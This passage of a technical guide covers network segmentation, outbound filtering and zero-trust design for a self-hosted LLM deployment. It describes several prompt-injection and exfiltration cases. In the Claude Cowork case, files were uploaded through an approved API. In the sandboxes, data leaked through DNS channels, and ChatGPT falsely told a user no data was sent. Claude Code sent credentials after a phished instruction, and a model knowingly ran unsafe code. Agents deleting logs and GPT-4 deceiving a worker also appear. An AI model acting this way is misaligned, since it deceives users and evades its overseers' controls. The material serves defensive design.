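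Cilium, a widely used plug-in, also has its own policy format, in which an empty rule has the opposite meaning. An ingress list containing only "- {}" accepts every connection in a standard policy but, as Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* shows, accepts none in Cilium's format. GitLab's developers once used it when trying to allow all traffic and found that it denied everything, according to GitLab's *Updates fromEndpoints&toEndpoints to be allow all*. This mistake is safer than accidentally allowing all traffic, since people soon notice blocked traffic. Cisco (2026) correctly uses the line to deny traffic in a published Cilium design for an on-premises AI system. An engineer who copied that line into a standard policy would open every pod in the namespace to all incoming connections.

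### Connections that network policies miss

A pod normally has its own address, but a pod with host networking uses the address of its node, the machine it runs on. Most plug-ins can't distinguish such a pod's traffic from the node's own. Kubernetes always lets a node connect to the pods running on it, so a pod with host networking on the same node as C can usually connect to C even if C's policy doesn't allow it.

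Monitoring agents often run in pods with host networking, including one in Cisco's design. By default, Kubernetes does not restrict who may create such pods. The security company Trend Micro recommends using an admission policy, a check Kubernetes makes before it accepts a new pod, to let only approved accounts create them. In the example, F should never have host networking, and I needs it only if its network hardware requires it. Cilium has an option that also applies policy to traffic from the local node.

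A plug-in needs a moment to process a new policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime may run unprotected. Operators should therefore create the policies before the services. Depending on the plug-in, a connection that is already open may also keep working after a new policy blocks it.

Default deny is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, the main protocols for carrying data between programs. Whether it blocks ping depends on the plug-in, so the Bonn hospital's ping test would be useful in a cluster too. The standard format has no way to log blocked connections, although some plug-ins can log them.

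### Rules for the whole cluster

Each standard policy applies to one namespace, and a new namespace allows all traffic by default. A team that installs a test copy of the gateway in its own namespace has to remember to restrict traffic there.

The Kubernetes project is developing ClusterNetworkPolicy for this purpose. It merges two earlier types of policy and sorts the rules into tiers, according to Kubernetes Network Policy API's *API update for v1alpha2* (2025). The cluster evaluates the tiers from the top down, as SecurityBrief UK describes for Google's managed Kubernetes.

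| Order | Tier | Possible use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admin | Forbid F to connect to I, whatever other policies permit |
| 2 | Ordinary network policies | Permit the twelve connections |
| 3 | Baseline | Block everything for pods that no ordinary policy covers |

The admin tier can explicitly deny a connection, which standard policies cannot do. If it denies the connection from F to I, a developer's policy allowing all traffic would not override that.

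*Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (Seetharaman, 2026) announced the new type in June 2026 and named three projects that already supported it, including the plug-in Calico. The type was still in alpha, so details could change. Calico 3.32 no longer enforces the earlier types, according to Tigera's *What's New in Calico v3.32*, so operators who adopted them have to convert their rules before upgrading. Otherwise, a cluster that relied on those types for default deny could lose it in a routine upgrade.

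Some plug-ins offer similar controls in their own formats. In Cilium's *Deny Policies*, an explicit deny rule overrides any allow rule, including one in a standard Kubernetes policy.

### Filtering by API path

Standard policies can't block vLLM's /pause path or LiteLLM's administrative functions, which share a port with ordinary model requests.

Cisco uses Cilium to tell such requests apart. In its example, a chatbot may only send POST requests to /v1/chat/completions on port 4000 of the LiteLLM gateway. It cannot reach the gateway's administrative paths or call a model directly. A rule like this would stop an intruder on O from attacking G through LiteLLM's connection test for tool servers, while still letting O send the prompts it needs to.

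A service mesh is another way to filter by path. It adds proxies that handle the traffic between services, usually encrypting it and checking each service's identity. In the older arrangement, every pod gets its own proxy, called a sidecar. Maarten Vandeperre of Red Hat recommends a mesh for AI systems and gives the example of an intruder who has compromised a web front end. If the mesh lets only the API gateway call the model, the intruder can't bypass the gateway's checks. Red Hat sells a service mesh, and Vandeperre gives no test results.

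The rule that keeps F away from I has to be enforced by the proxy on I's side. Istio's *Security Best Practices*, the guide for a widely used mesh, explains that a program and its sidecar proxy have almost no security boundary between them. An intruder on F may be able to remove the redirection or replace the proxy, and then send traffic that avoids it, but can't bypass the sidecar on another pod.

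Istio's newer ambient mode moves the basic proxy out of the pod and runs one on each node, so an intruder on F no longer controls the proxy. But Istio's *Security Model* notes that this proxy holds the private keys of every mesh service on its node. Someone who took over the proxy on a node shared by F and O could impersonate both.

Path rules also fail when the proxy and the service interpret a path differently. Istio's guide gives the example of a rule that blocks /data/secret. Istio doesn't merge double slashes by default, so a request for /data//secret doesn't match the rule, but a server that ignores the extra slash still returns the secret. Allowing only the few paths that callers need is safer, because the proxy then refuses unexpected spellings.

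A mesh redirects only TCP traffic and skips certain ports, including port 22. Istio's developers recommend using network policies as well. With both in place, the node still enforces a network policy against an intruder on F who bypasses the local proxy, and the mesh still checks the path of O's permitted connection to G.

### A ready-made policy for Ray

Ray runs any program sent to it, so a Ray cluster needs these policies from the moment it starts. In version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for AI workloads, the software that manages Ray clusters automatically adds network policies to each new cluster. These policies limit traffic to the cluster's own pods. The platform also encrypts and authenticates traffic inside the cluster and requires staff to log in before opening Ray's dashboard.

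Researchers often create Ray clusters for short experiments, so automatic policies help because nobody has to remember to add them. The program on O that accepts F's tasks will need an exception if it runs outside the Ray cluster. That exception should cover only this program, since a rule admitting the whole namespace could also admit F. Red Hat is describing its own product and does not report any attempts to break through the policies.

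### Virtual LANs and the management network

The physical network is below the cluster. A virtual LAN (VLAN) divides one switch into several networks by marking traffic with a number and delivering it only to ports in the same VLAN. The company could turn each subnet of its cloud plan into a VLAN. Machines in different VLANs can communicate only through a router, but a router without filtering rules normally forwards everything. Traffic within a VLAN doesn't pass through the router, so if O and G were in the same VLAN, they would need their own firewalls.

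Servers that run containers often use a switch port that carries several VLANs. An intruder with administrator rights on such a server can mark traffic with any VLAN number the port accepts and so join that VLAN. Each port should carry only the VLANs its server needs, and it is best to run F on different servers from the services behind it.

Cisco documents these layers in a laboratory system in Atlanta, which has ten servers and 16 GPUs in two Kubernetes clusters. One cluster inspects prompts and answers, and the other runs the models and the vector store. Each has its own VLAN (2300 and 2301) and subnet. Both subnets share one routing table, so the VLANs alone don't block traffic between the clusters. Cisco writes that the clusters share no subnet, but the case study's configuration table lists the same network, 10.6.41.0/24, for both clusters' nodes.

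Cisco planned five boundaries around the data and had deployed the inner three. It had put the firewall for the outer edge in the rack but had not configured it. Every AI namespace is supposed to start with default deny, but Cisco had not yet run the two tests that would show whether this works. In the first, a pod in a new namespace would try to reach a model. In the second, an intruder's move from one service to another would have to fail and appear in the logs. Cisco lists these gaps openly, although it sells most of the products involved. The case study provides a detailed plan to copy, but little evidence so far that the plan stops an intruder.

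The design can also expose a service by accident, as managed clusters in the cloud can. When an engineer creates a service of type "LoadBalancer", the cluster assigns it an address and announces a route to the physical switches, which pass the route on towards the outside network. The pod's policy then has to block unwanted callers.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main one is off. In Cisco's installation, administrators used these controllers to load an installation disc on each server and restart it. Anyone with the same access could replace a server's operating system and every firewall rule on it. Cisco therefore puts the controllers on a separate management network. None of the example's ten services needs a route to that network, and administrators should enter it through a protected machine. The ten controllers in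 Atlanta share one subnet, so an intruder who got into it could try to break into all of them.

### The GPU interconnect

When a model is too large for one server, the machines in I exchange data over a very fast network of their own. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes NVLink, which connects GPUs inside a server, from InfiniBand, which connects servers. InfiniBand uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory with little work for either machine's processor. With an extension called GPUDirect RDMA, the card can access GPU memory directly.

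Ordinary traffic passes through the kernel, where Linux applies its firewall rules. RDMA traffic bypasses the kernel, as Red Hat's *Configuring InfiniBand and RDMA networks* explains. Neither a host firewall like the one in Bonn nor a service mesh would filter it. A fast network card may also give a pod a second network connection, which OpenShift covers with a separate kind of policy. According to Red Hat's *Hardware networks*, those policies are a preview feature and work only with cards that the kernel controls.

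RDMA has its own access check. To share a region of memory, a machine registers it with the network card and issues a key. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that anyone who has the key and the memory address can read or change that region without a further login. If a key leaked, an intruder with access to the interconnect could copy prompts from I's memory, and the software on I might not detect it. Bypassing the kernel also rules out the usual encryption, although some network cards can encrypt the traffic themselves, as *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes.

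The operator therefore has to set limits in the interconnect itself. According to NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment, a central program called the subnet manager configures an InfiniBand network and keeps individual machines from changing their own access. The switches in HPE's Slingshot, a similar network for supercomputers, can deliver data only between cards that belong to the same virtual network.

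Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, found that Slingshot checks a program's Linux user ID before letting it join a virtual network. This check is weaker inside a container, where a user may be able to choose any ID and pose as someone else. The researchers changed the driver to check which container network the program belongs to, which the program can't alter. Their system gives each Kubernetes job its own virtual network and waits 30 seconds before reusing that network's number, so that leftover pods from an old job can't join a new job's network. They measured how much this slowed the network but didn't test how well it resisted attack, and two of the four researchers work for HPE, which makes Slingshot.

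The check happens only when a program first opens its connection to the card, so an intruder who takes over a running inference worker keeps the worker's access to the other machines. In the example, only I's machines should be on the interconnect, and G should reach them over an ordinary network where firewall rules apply. A storage server attached to both networks needs particular care, because an intruder who took it over could bypass those rules.

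A company can avoid the problem if its models fit on one server. The hospital in Bonn ran its 671-billion-parameter model on one server, at about 25 tokens a second for each user. The largest model in Cisco's laboratory has 70 billion parameters and uses two GPUs in the same server. Cisco's servers contain network cards for a GPU interconnect, but Cisco left the cards unused.

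## Why must outbound traffic be restricted as well?

An intruder who gets a program running on one of the ten services usually wants it to connect out to the internet. The intruder can use that connection to confirm that the attack worked, download more programs and send out stolen data. Outbound rules hinder all three, even when the rules on incoming connections have failed.

### What an intruder uses outbound connections for

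The attackers who targeted Wiz's decoys learned that a hidden command had run when it contacted one of their servers. If the orchestrator (O) can't contact outside addresses, attackers can't tell this way whether the command ran.

The first program an intruder runs is often small and serves mainly to download others. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products, one that helped developers fix bugs and one that let users build their own chatbots. In the bug-fixing product, the testers had a container open a connection to an outside server, then uploaded more programs to the container over that connection. The container could also read cloud storage that held copies of customers' code. In the chatbot product, the container had no outbound restrictions.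 Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, but both had gone through a company's normal development and review.

Some data can leave without any new outbound connection. An intruder who came in through the public proxy (P) may be able to receive stolen documents in answers from the front-end model (F), because firewalls let replies through automatically. Outbound rules don't block this route, but the company can log and limit what passes through P.

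### The open way out of a private subnet

Machines in a private subnet often need updates or outside services, so operators commonly add a network address translation (NAT) gateway. When the AI gateway (G) at 10.20.2.10 contacts a model provider, the NAT gateway forwards the connection using a public address and translates the replies back. AWS's *NAT gateways* explains that outside services can't start a connection to the machines behind a NAT gateway.

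An intruder's program running behind the NAT gateway starts the connection itself. The attacker's commands then arrive as replies, which a rule against incoming connections doesn't block. A basic NAT setup doesn't restrict destinations either, so if an operator adds the gateway but keeps the default outbound permission in AWS's security groups, programs in the subnet can still connect to any outside address.

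In the example's address plan, O and G share a subnet, so adding a route to the NAT gateway for G unintentionally gives O outbound access too. The operator can put G in its own subnet, restrict O's security group, or do both.

AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* recommends removing every outbound rule from the network's default security group, in case someone launches a machine without choosing another group. It adds that a managed Redis cache needs no outbound rules unless it acts as a client, which the example's cache (C) never does.

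### Four ways to limit destinations

The strictest control is to have no outbound route. A program on C that tries to contact an outside address then fails on every port, and nobody has to maintain a list. Name lookups may still reach the outside through the cloud provider's DNS server, and data may still leave through a private endpoint for storage if the endpoint's policy allows it. The main drawback is that everything the service used to download must now come from inside the network. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, estimates about $102 a month for seven private endpoints in two zones, compared with about $32 for a NAT gateway.

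Rules can instead permit a few fixed addresses. This suits destinations whose addresses rarely change, such as the hospital systems that Bonn's server may contact, and it blocks every other address regardless of the name a program uses for it. But large outside services change addresses often. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, calls address rules insufficient for this reason and uses rules based on names. An outdated address list blocks legitimate requests and may permit an address that now belongs to someone else. Address rules need no extra software, so most of the cost is staff time.

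A firewall that filters by host name keeps working when a host's address changes. A program normally sends the host name unencrypted at the start of an encrypted web connection, and the firewall can check it against a list of permitted names. But Classmethod, a Japanese cloud company, points out that such a firewall will allow a connection to an unlisted address if the program sends a permitted name instead of the real one.

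A proxy that looks up the address itself is harder to fool, because the program gives it a host name and the proxy determines where to connect. AWS has a managed proxy of this kind in public preview and lists checks against false host names among its functions. AWS's ordinary name-filtering firewall costs about $274 a month for each endpoint, according to the sample design. Someone also has to maintain the list of permitted hosts, and a permitted host may offer functions that the operator never meant to allow.

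To tell those functions apart, the proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect its content and encrypt it again before sending it on. The operator can then permit one path on a host and refuse uploads to another. Without decryption, as AWS notes, the proxy can filter only by the DNS lookup, the IP address or the stated hostname.

Inspection requires every client to trust a certificate that the operator controls. According to *AWS Network FirewallでTLSインスペクションを有効化せずRoute 53 DNS Firewallと組み合わせてSNIスプーフィングを緩和しようとしてみた* (のんピ, 2026), inspection also raises AWS's fixed firewall charges by a factor of about 2.7. It can miss data that an intruder has encrypted or disguised before sending. The proxy also handles G's provider keys and prompts in readable form, so it needs as much protection as G.

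### A permitted host that many customers share

A filter that permits traffic by host name can still let data out through an approved host. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine. The machine could contact only approved hosts, including Anthropic's own API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that outside researchers used a malicious file to make Claude upload a user's files through that API to an attacker's account, and the filter allowed the upload because the host was approved.

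Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only the session token issued to that machine. A request with an attacker's token now fails, even though it goes to the same host.

G has the same weakness. It must reach its model providers, and anyone can open an account with most of them. An intruder on G could use a key from their own account to upload the company's documents there. An inspecting proxy can prevent this by accepting only the company's keys. However, an intruder on G can also read those keys. They could upload documents to the company's own account and then download them from elsewhere with the same key, unless the provider limits where the key works. The proxy should therefore also block any function that G doesn't need, such as file storage.

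Public code hosts and storage services carry a similar risk, because any customer can publish or receive files there. AWS's sample design permits all names under githubusercontent.com, which AWS acknowledges could let data out. Listing exact names is safer where the software allows it.

### Name lookups as a channel

Before a program contacts a host by name, it sends a DNS server a query for the address. If that server doesn't have the address, it passes the query on to a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data in the queried names and send instructions in the responses, without the program opening a connection to the attacker's machine.

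The program itself contacts only the company's or cloud provider's DNS server, so rules that block outside addresses don't stop this. In the Kubernetes version of the example, the policy that permits DNS can reopen a route that default deny had closed, because a cluster's DNS server normally forwards queries for outside names.

The remedy is a DNS server that resolves only approved names. C, the vector store (V) and the trace store (S) never open connections, so they don't need to resolve outside names. If G sends its requests through a proxy, the proxy can resolve the names for it, so G doesn't need to either.

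AWS's sample design includes a DNS firewall that costs less than $1 a month, but an operator who copies the design should check three settings. The firewall starts in observation mode, which records unapproved lookups without blocking them, and AWS suggests studying the records for one to two weeks before turning on blocking. If the firewall fails, it lets all lookups through so that agents aren't interrupted mid-task. The list of approved names covers everything under amazonaws.com, which includes many other companies' services.

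A DNS filter also doesn't stop a program that connects directly to an IP address. AWS's designers accept this gap for an agent that makes mistakes, but not for a skilled attacker. The operator has to treat an intruder on F as a skilled attacker, and therefore needs to filter connections as well. Classmethod notes the drawback that the operator then has to keep the list of permitted names in two places.

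### Tools that run code

A code-running tool is the hardest part of a deployment to contain, because it lets users run code by design. When a customer asks an assistant to analyse a spreadsheet, the model may write and run a program. An attacker can use a request or a file to lead the model to write a harmful program, without needing a software flaw.

The container of vLLM's demonstration tool has no network isolation by default, so code running in it may be able to reach internal services and the metadata service. With Docker's usual settings, the code can generally reach the internet too, so it could immediately send out stolen cloud credentials.

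The model's judgement is a weak safeguard here. In one of IBM's tests, the model recognised that the code it was writing might be unsafe and ran it anyway. In an exercise at Anthropic, an employee deceived by a phishing message gave Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect AWS credentials and send them outside. InfoQ reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A firewall would have applied the same rules to the transfer however reasonable the instruction sounded.

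Managed sandboxes are meant to restrict outbound traffic, but researchers found the same gap in two of them. The first was Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents. AWS originally described its Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that the mode still allowed lookups of outside names, which an attacker could use to control the sandbox and take data out.

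BeyondTrust, a security company, reported this on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it later that month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needs lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the channel in mid-April. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap and reported it in November 2025.

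The sandbox's cloud permissions determined how much an attacker could have taken. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the account. An operator who trusted the sandbox had little reason to notice how broad those permissions were. Even a well-isolated code tool should have access only to the files it needs for the current task.

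AWS recommends VPC mode, in which the operator controls the network, to customers who want complete isolation. An automatic AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in Sandbox or Public mode. But Gebala found in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode also let DNS lookups out unless the operator added a DNS firewall.

The second case was ChatGPT's environment for running Python. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the environment blocked ordinary outbound connections but not name lookups. One malicious prompt could make later messages and uploaded files leak through those lookups. In a demonstration with medical results, ChatGPT told the user that it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem on its own, and it finished deploying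 a fix on 20 February 2026.

Check Point and the two research teams that examined AgentCore all demonstrated the problem with their own test data, so their findings aren't evidence that anyone lost data to attackers. Given these findings, an operator should test DNS lookups separately from ordinary connections before relying on a sandbox's label.

### What restriction costs a coding agent

Some legitimate code needs the internet, usually to download packages. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 coding agents coped with security restrictions on 89 tasks. The strictest setting sent all outbound traffic through a proxy that permitted 205 domains.

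The standard solutions to 36 of the tasks needed something from the internet. Together they used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list of permitted hosts. But the outbound restriction alone made only one task impossible, because the agents could get equivalent files for the others from hosts on the list.

Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent. These drops overstate the effect of outbound filtering, because the same setting also made most files read-only and removed administrative rights. Outbound requests were blocked more often than any other kind of action, and runs with at least one blocked request had about ten on average. An alert for every blocked connection would therefore produce many false alarms from non-malicious agents.

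Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, but not how well they stop attackers. There is little research on their effectiveness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one paper for its category on controlling outbound network traffic.

### Outbound rules for the example

The company can now decide what each service may contact on the internet. It adds two tools, one that browses the web and one that runs code.

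| Service | Outbound internet access |
|---|---|
| P, F | None, since replies use the connections that customers opened |
| O | None, since tools that need the web run elsewhere |
| G | Its model providers only, through a proxy |
| Inference cluster (I) | None, since models come from an internal mirror |
| C, V, S | None |
| Telemetry collector (T), dashboard (D) | None, unless the company uses an outside monitoring service |
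| Code-running tool | None |
| Web-browsing tool | Public websites, but no private addresses |

An internal mirror is a server that keeps approved copies of files from outside. A separate build machine downloads a model, staff check its source and record its hash, and the build machine copies it to the mirror. I then loads the model from the mirror with a read-only credential. Anyone who can write to the mirror can change the model that every customer uses, so neither I nor O should have write access.

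The code-running tool needs its own mirror for software packages. If it shared the mirror that holds the models, an intruder who broke into that mirror from the code tool could replace them. The package mirror should hold only files that the build machine has put there. Some mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so an intruder could publish a program on a public index and then download it through the mirror.

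Delaying the copying of new releases to the mirror also helps. The poisoned LiteLLM release was public for about two hours, so a mirror with a three-day delay would never have received it. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so staff need a way to approve them sooner.

Service I might need internet access mainly to fetch pictures that customers link to. An operator who lets vLLM fetch them should set its list of permitted media domains, which also covers links in batch jobs, and turn off redirects (`VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0`), because a permitted site could otherwise redirect vLLM to an unlisted address. If the web-browsing tool fetches the pictures instead and they reach service I through services O and G, service I needs no outbound route.

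The web-browsing tool can't be limited to a short list of hosts, so it belongs in its own segment. It accepts tasks from O, holds no credentials and starts each task in a fresh container. The segment's rules should block private addresses and the metadata service. On AWS, an access control list on the subnet can allow everything except private addresses, which a security group can't do. After looking up a name, the tool should also check the resulting address, as the proxy in Davidovich and colleagues' tests did, so that a public name can't lead it to a private machine.

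With the outbound proxy, the two tools and the two mirrors, the deployment has 15 services and 210 ordered pairs (15 × 14). It needs 17 connections: the original 12, G to the proxy, O to each tool, I to the model mirror, and the code tool to the package mirror. The tools don't need to connect to T because O can record what they do.

An intruder on C, V, I, T, S, D or the code tool now has no permitted path to the internet, direct or indirect. An intruder on F still has two indirect paths, one through O to the web-browsing tool and one through O and G to a model provider.

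The path through the browsing tool is harder to control. An attacker who manipulates O can have the tool request a page on the attacker's website and put a customer's details in the page's address. The firewall cannot distinguish this request from any other visit to a website, so the tool itself has to limit which addresses it accepts, for example to links that the customer supplied or that a search returned. Check Point notes that ChatGPT's web search has a similar safeguard, which keeps sensitive parts of a conversation out of the addresses it requests.

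## Is a private network enough, or must each service also check who is calling?

Firewall rules determine which machines may connect to the orchestrator, but they don't identify which program is calling or on whose behalf, or limit what it may ask for. Some operators accept this and let each service trust every request from inside its network segment. Others make each service check who is calling, even on a private network, an approach known as zero trust.

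### The case for each approach

A service that trusts every caller on its network segment is simple to run. Operators don't have to distribute keys or renew certificates, and checks don't delay requests. Speed matters most inside the inference cluster (I), where machines exchange data so often that even a short delay for each check would slow every answer.

A firewall also blocks a connection before the service reads anything from the caller. A login check has to process data from unknown callers, and it may handle that data incorrectly. For example, one flaw in the LiteLLM gateway let callers in with any string as their token. An intruder on the front-end model (F) can't exploit a flaw like that without a route to the AI gateway (G).

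The usual reference for zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It argues that a defended perimeter does nothing to slow attackers once they are inside, and proposes that a company treat its own network as no more trustworthy than any other. A service should not trust a machine because of its location or owner, and must authenticate each caller and check its permissions before a session begins. The Jericho Forum publicised the idea in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research company Forrester.

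Rose and colleagues were responding to remote staff, personal devices and cloud services, not language models, but their assumption that an attacker is already inside the network also fits a deployment in which F takes input from the public. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, apply the same assumption to systems of several cooperating models. They argue that models improve too quickly for designers to draw clear boundaries around them. Their example is GPT-4, which recruited a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The example supports their case only weakly, because a CAPTCHA is more like an identity check than a network boundary.

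The two approaches are easy to combine. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to use both. They count microsegmentation, which divides a network into very small segments, as one way to build zero trust.

### Three failures in the example

If the company uses only firewall rules, the network allows the original twelve connections and no service checks its callers. If it uses only identity checks, the network allows all 90 connections and each service is supposed to refuse callers it doesn't know.

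| Failure | Firewall rules only | Identity checks only |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder runs code on F | The intruder reaches O and the telemetry collector (T), which accept any request | The intruder can connect to all nine services but has credentials only for O and T |
| A wrong rule lets F connect to the cache (C) | C answers | C refuses |
| An intruder on F has stolen O's credential for G | The firewall blocks the connection | G accepts the intruder as O |

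Identity checks protect services from an intruder on the network only if those services check callers on every port and path, and much of the software doesn't. vLLM's API key covers only some paths, and PyTorch's ports have no login, so an intruder on an open network might take over a service without any credential.

The broad "internal" security group described earlier could be enough to cause the second failure. If C is a Redis server without a password, the intruder can read other customers' sessions. If C has a separate account for O, it rejects the intruder and can log the attempt, which is a useful alarm because F has no reason to contact C.

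In the third case, the intruder might have found O's key in a trace or in a settings file that several services share. The firewall makes the key useless on F. If the intruder has taken over O itself, neither approach helps, because the intruder has the right key and is connecting from the right service.

Using both therefore protects against a wrong rule or a stolen key, provided one mistake doesn't defeat both. If each layer failed in one deployment out of 50, both would fail in one out of 2,500 if the failures were independent, but they often aren't. In Kubernetes, anyone with permission to create pods in O's namespace can start one with O's label and service account. That pod gets both O's network access and O's identity, so only the company's deployment system should have that permission.

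### What F has to prove when it calls O

The firewall already lets F connect to O on port 8080. Mutual TLS adds proof of identity on both sides. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the encryption that secure websites use, and normally only the server proves its identity. It does so with a certificate, a file that ties a name to a public key and carries the signature of an authority that the other side trusts. In mutual TLS the caller needs a certificate too:

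1. F connects to O, and the two agree on temporary encryption keys.
2. O sends a certificate with the name "orchestrator" and signs the exchange so far with its private key. F checks the name, the signatures and the expiry date.
3. O asks for F's certificate. F sends one with the name "front-end" and signs in the same way.
4. O looks up what "front-end" may do.

If someone puts another machine in F's security group by mistake, the firewall lets that machine through, but O refuses its connection because it doesn't have F's private key. Mutual TLS also keeps an intruder elsewhere on the network from reading the traffic or posing as O to collect customers' messages. Mutual TLS doesn't stop an intruder who runs code in F's process, because that intruder can use F's key.

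Operators can easily leave out the fourth step. If O accepts any certificate that the company's authority has signed, all nine other services can call it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government agencies from five countries, recommends mutual TLS for all calls between agents and from agents to services. It recommends this for non-repudiation, which means that a caller can't later deny having made a request. Mutual TLS doesn't really provide this. It shows the receiver who is calling, but both sides hold the keys that protect the messages, so the receiver could have forged its own record of a request. The caller has to sign the request itself for anyone to prove later who sent it. The guidance separately recommends signatures for commands.

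**Short-lived identities.** The company can issue certificates that expire after an hour. A thief who copies F's certificate and private key from a backup can then use them for an hour at most. A short lifetime does little against an intruder who stays on F and receives each new certificate when F does. An hour is also a long time for an AI agent like the one Amazon recorded, which carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes.

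Short certificate lifetimes create more work for the service that issues the certificates. If ten services each renew a one-hour certificate every 30 minutes, the issuing service handles 480 renewals a day. If it fails, the first services lose their connections after half an hour and the last after an hour. Anyone who controls the issuing service can also create an identity for any service, so it needs stricter protection than O does.

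With separate credentials, T can tell F, O and G apart, and staff who find an intruder on F can revoke F's access without cutting off the other two. Neither is possible if all three share one key for sending records to T. Ray's token has this weakness because a whole cluster shares it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own keys and be listed in a central registry, and they want services to refuse any key that isn't listed. They also want staff to regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison would catch a test copy of O that someone shut down months ago without revoking its key.

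**Permissions for each operation.** Once O has verified that F is calling, it can limit which operations F may request. F needs to start tasks from a fixed list, read the results of tasks it started, and cancel them. O can refuse everything else, such as a request to change a tool's settings. As with vLLM's /pause path, a firewall rule for the port can't distinguish between these requests.

An intruder on F could still start a permitted task for the wrong customer. O would then use its own broad access to fetch that customer's documents from the vector store (V). This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access acts for a caller who should have less. Australian Signals Directorate guidance illustrates it with a hypothetical procurement agent. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve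 payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

O can avoid this by requiring proof of the customer's identity as well as F's. When a customer logs in, a login service separate from F issues a signed token that contains the customer's number and expires after, say, ten minutes. F passes the token along with the task. O checks the signature and uses the number in the token for every lookup, ignoring any customer number in the task. An intruder on F can then act only for customers whose tokens pass through F during the break-in, though on a busy service that could still be thousands of people a day.

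### When to check again

An agent that checks its permissions only at start-up may go on using them after staff have withdrawn them. The six agencies therefore recommend that a central service decide whether to allow each request at the time it is made.

CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) explains how such a system works. A program in front of the protected service, called the policy enforcement point, holds each request and sends the caller's identity and other details to a policy decision point. The decision point applies the company's rules, consults other sources if necessary, records its decision and returns it to the enforcement point. If monitoring flagged F as suspicious, O could refuse F's next request without anyone editing a firewall rule.

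Every request then depends on the decision point. If it fails, O has to refuse everyone or admit everyone, and refusing everyone takes the assistant offline. O can reduce the load on the decision point by reusing each decision for 30 seconds, but when staff revoke a caller's access, the caller would keep it for up to 30 seconds longer.

This overhead is reasonable when F calls O or O calls G, where one check covers a whole task or answer. Inside I, the firewall around the cluster still has to provide most of the protection.

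### Injected instructions with a valid identity

Suppose a customer uploads a letter with a hidden instruction to refund an order twice. F passes the letter to O. The firewall permits the connection, F's certificate is genuine, F may start this kind of task, and the customer's token is valid. O adds the letter to a prompt, and the model may follow the instruction. The checks all work as intended, but they only concern who is sending the request. A signature from F wouldn't help either, since it would only prove that the letter, including the hidden instruction, came from F unaltered.

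Liu and colleagues point out that one model's corrupted output can become harmful input for the next. A poisoned document in V can also reach O in a reply, over a connection that O opened.

Liu and colleagues want systems to treat every model output as potentially malicious and to formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. An engineer could specify that a valid refund request has an order number and an amount, but nobody can write such a specification for a paragraph of ordinary prose.

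Since O can't reliably recognise injected instructions, the operator has to limit what O can do after reading them. Several of these controls come from the six agencies' guidance:

- Ordinary code, not the model, chooses the tools for each task. A question about a parcel gets the order-lookup tool and nothing else.
- Ordinary code also fills in the customer's number from the token, so injected text can't select another customer.
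- The part of O that reads letters can't change any records. It passes an order number and one of a few fixed request types to a separate part that can issue refunds.
- The refund tool enforces its own limits, such as one refund per order.
- A member of staff approves actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The operator decides in advance which actions these are, and the model has no say in it.
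- O can't change its own permissions or delete logs.

The last control addresses another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

With these controls, the second refund fails because the tool has already refunded the order. The attacker can still try to get one undeserved refund by making the model misread the letter as a complaint about faulty goods. If the tool pays up to €50 without approval, someone with 40 accounts and a suitable order on each could take €2,000.

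Human approval also has weaknesses. Staff should see the exact action O would take, because injected text may have shaped the model's summary of it. They will probably also stop reading carefully if they have to approve hundreds of harmless requests a day. The agencies suggest a second agent that checks each task against the company's policy. That agent could follow the same hidden instruction if it reads the letter, so it is safer to show it only the order number, the amount and the request type.

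### What official guidance asks for

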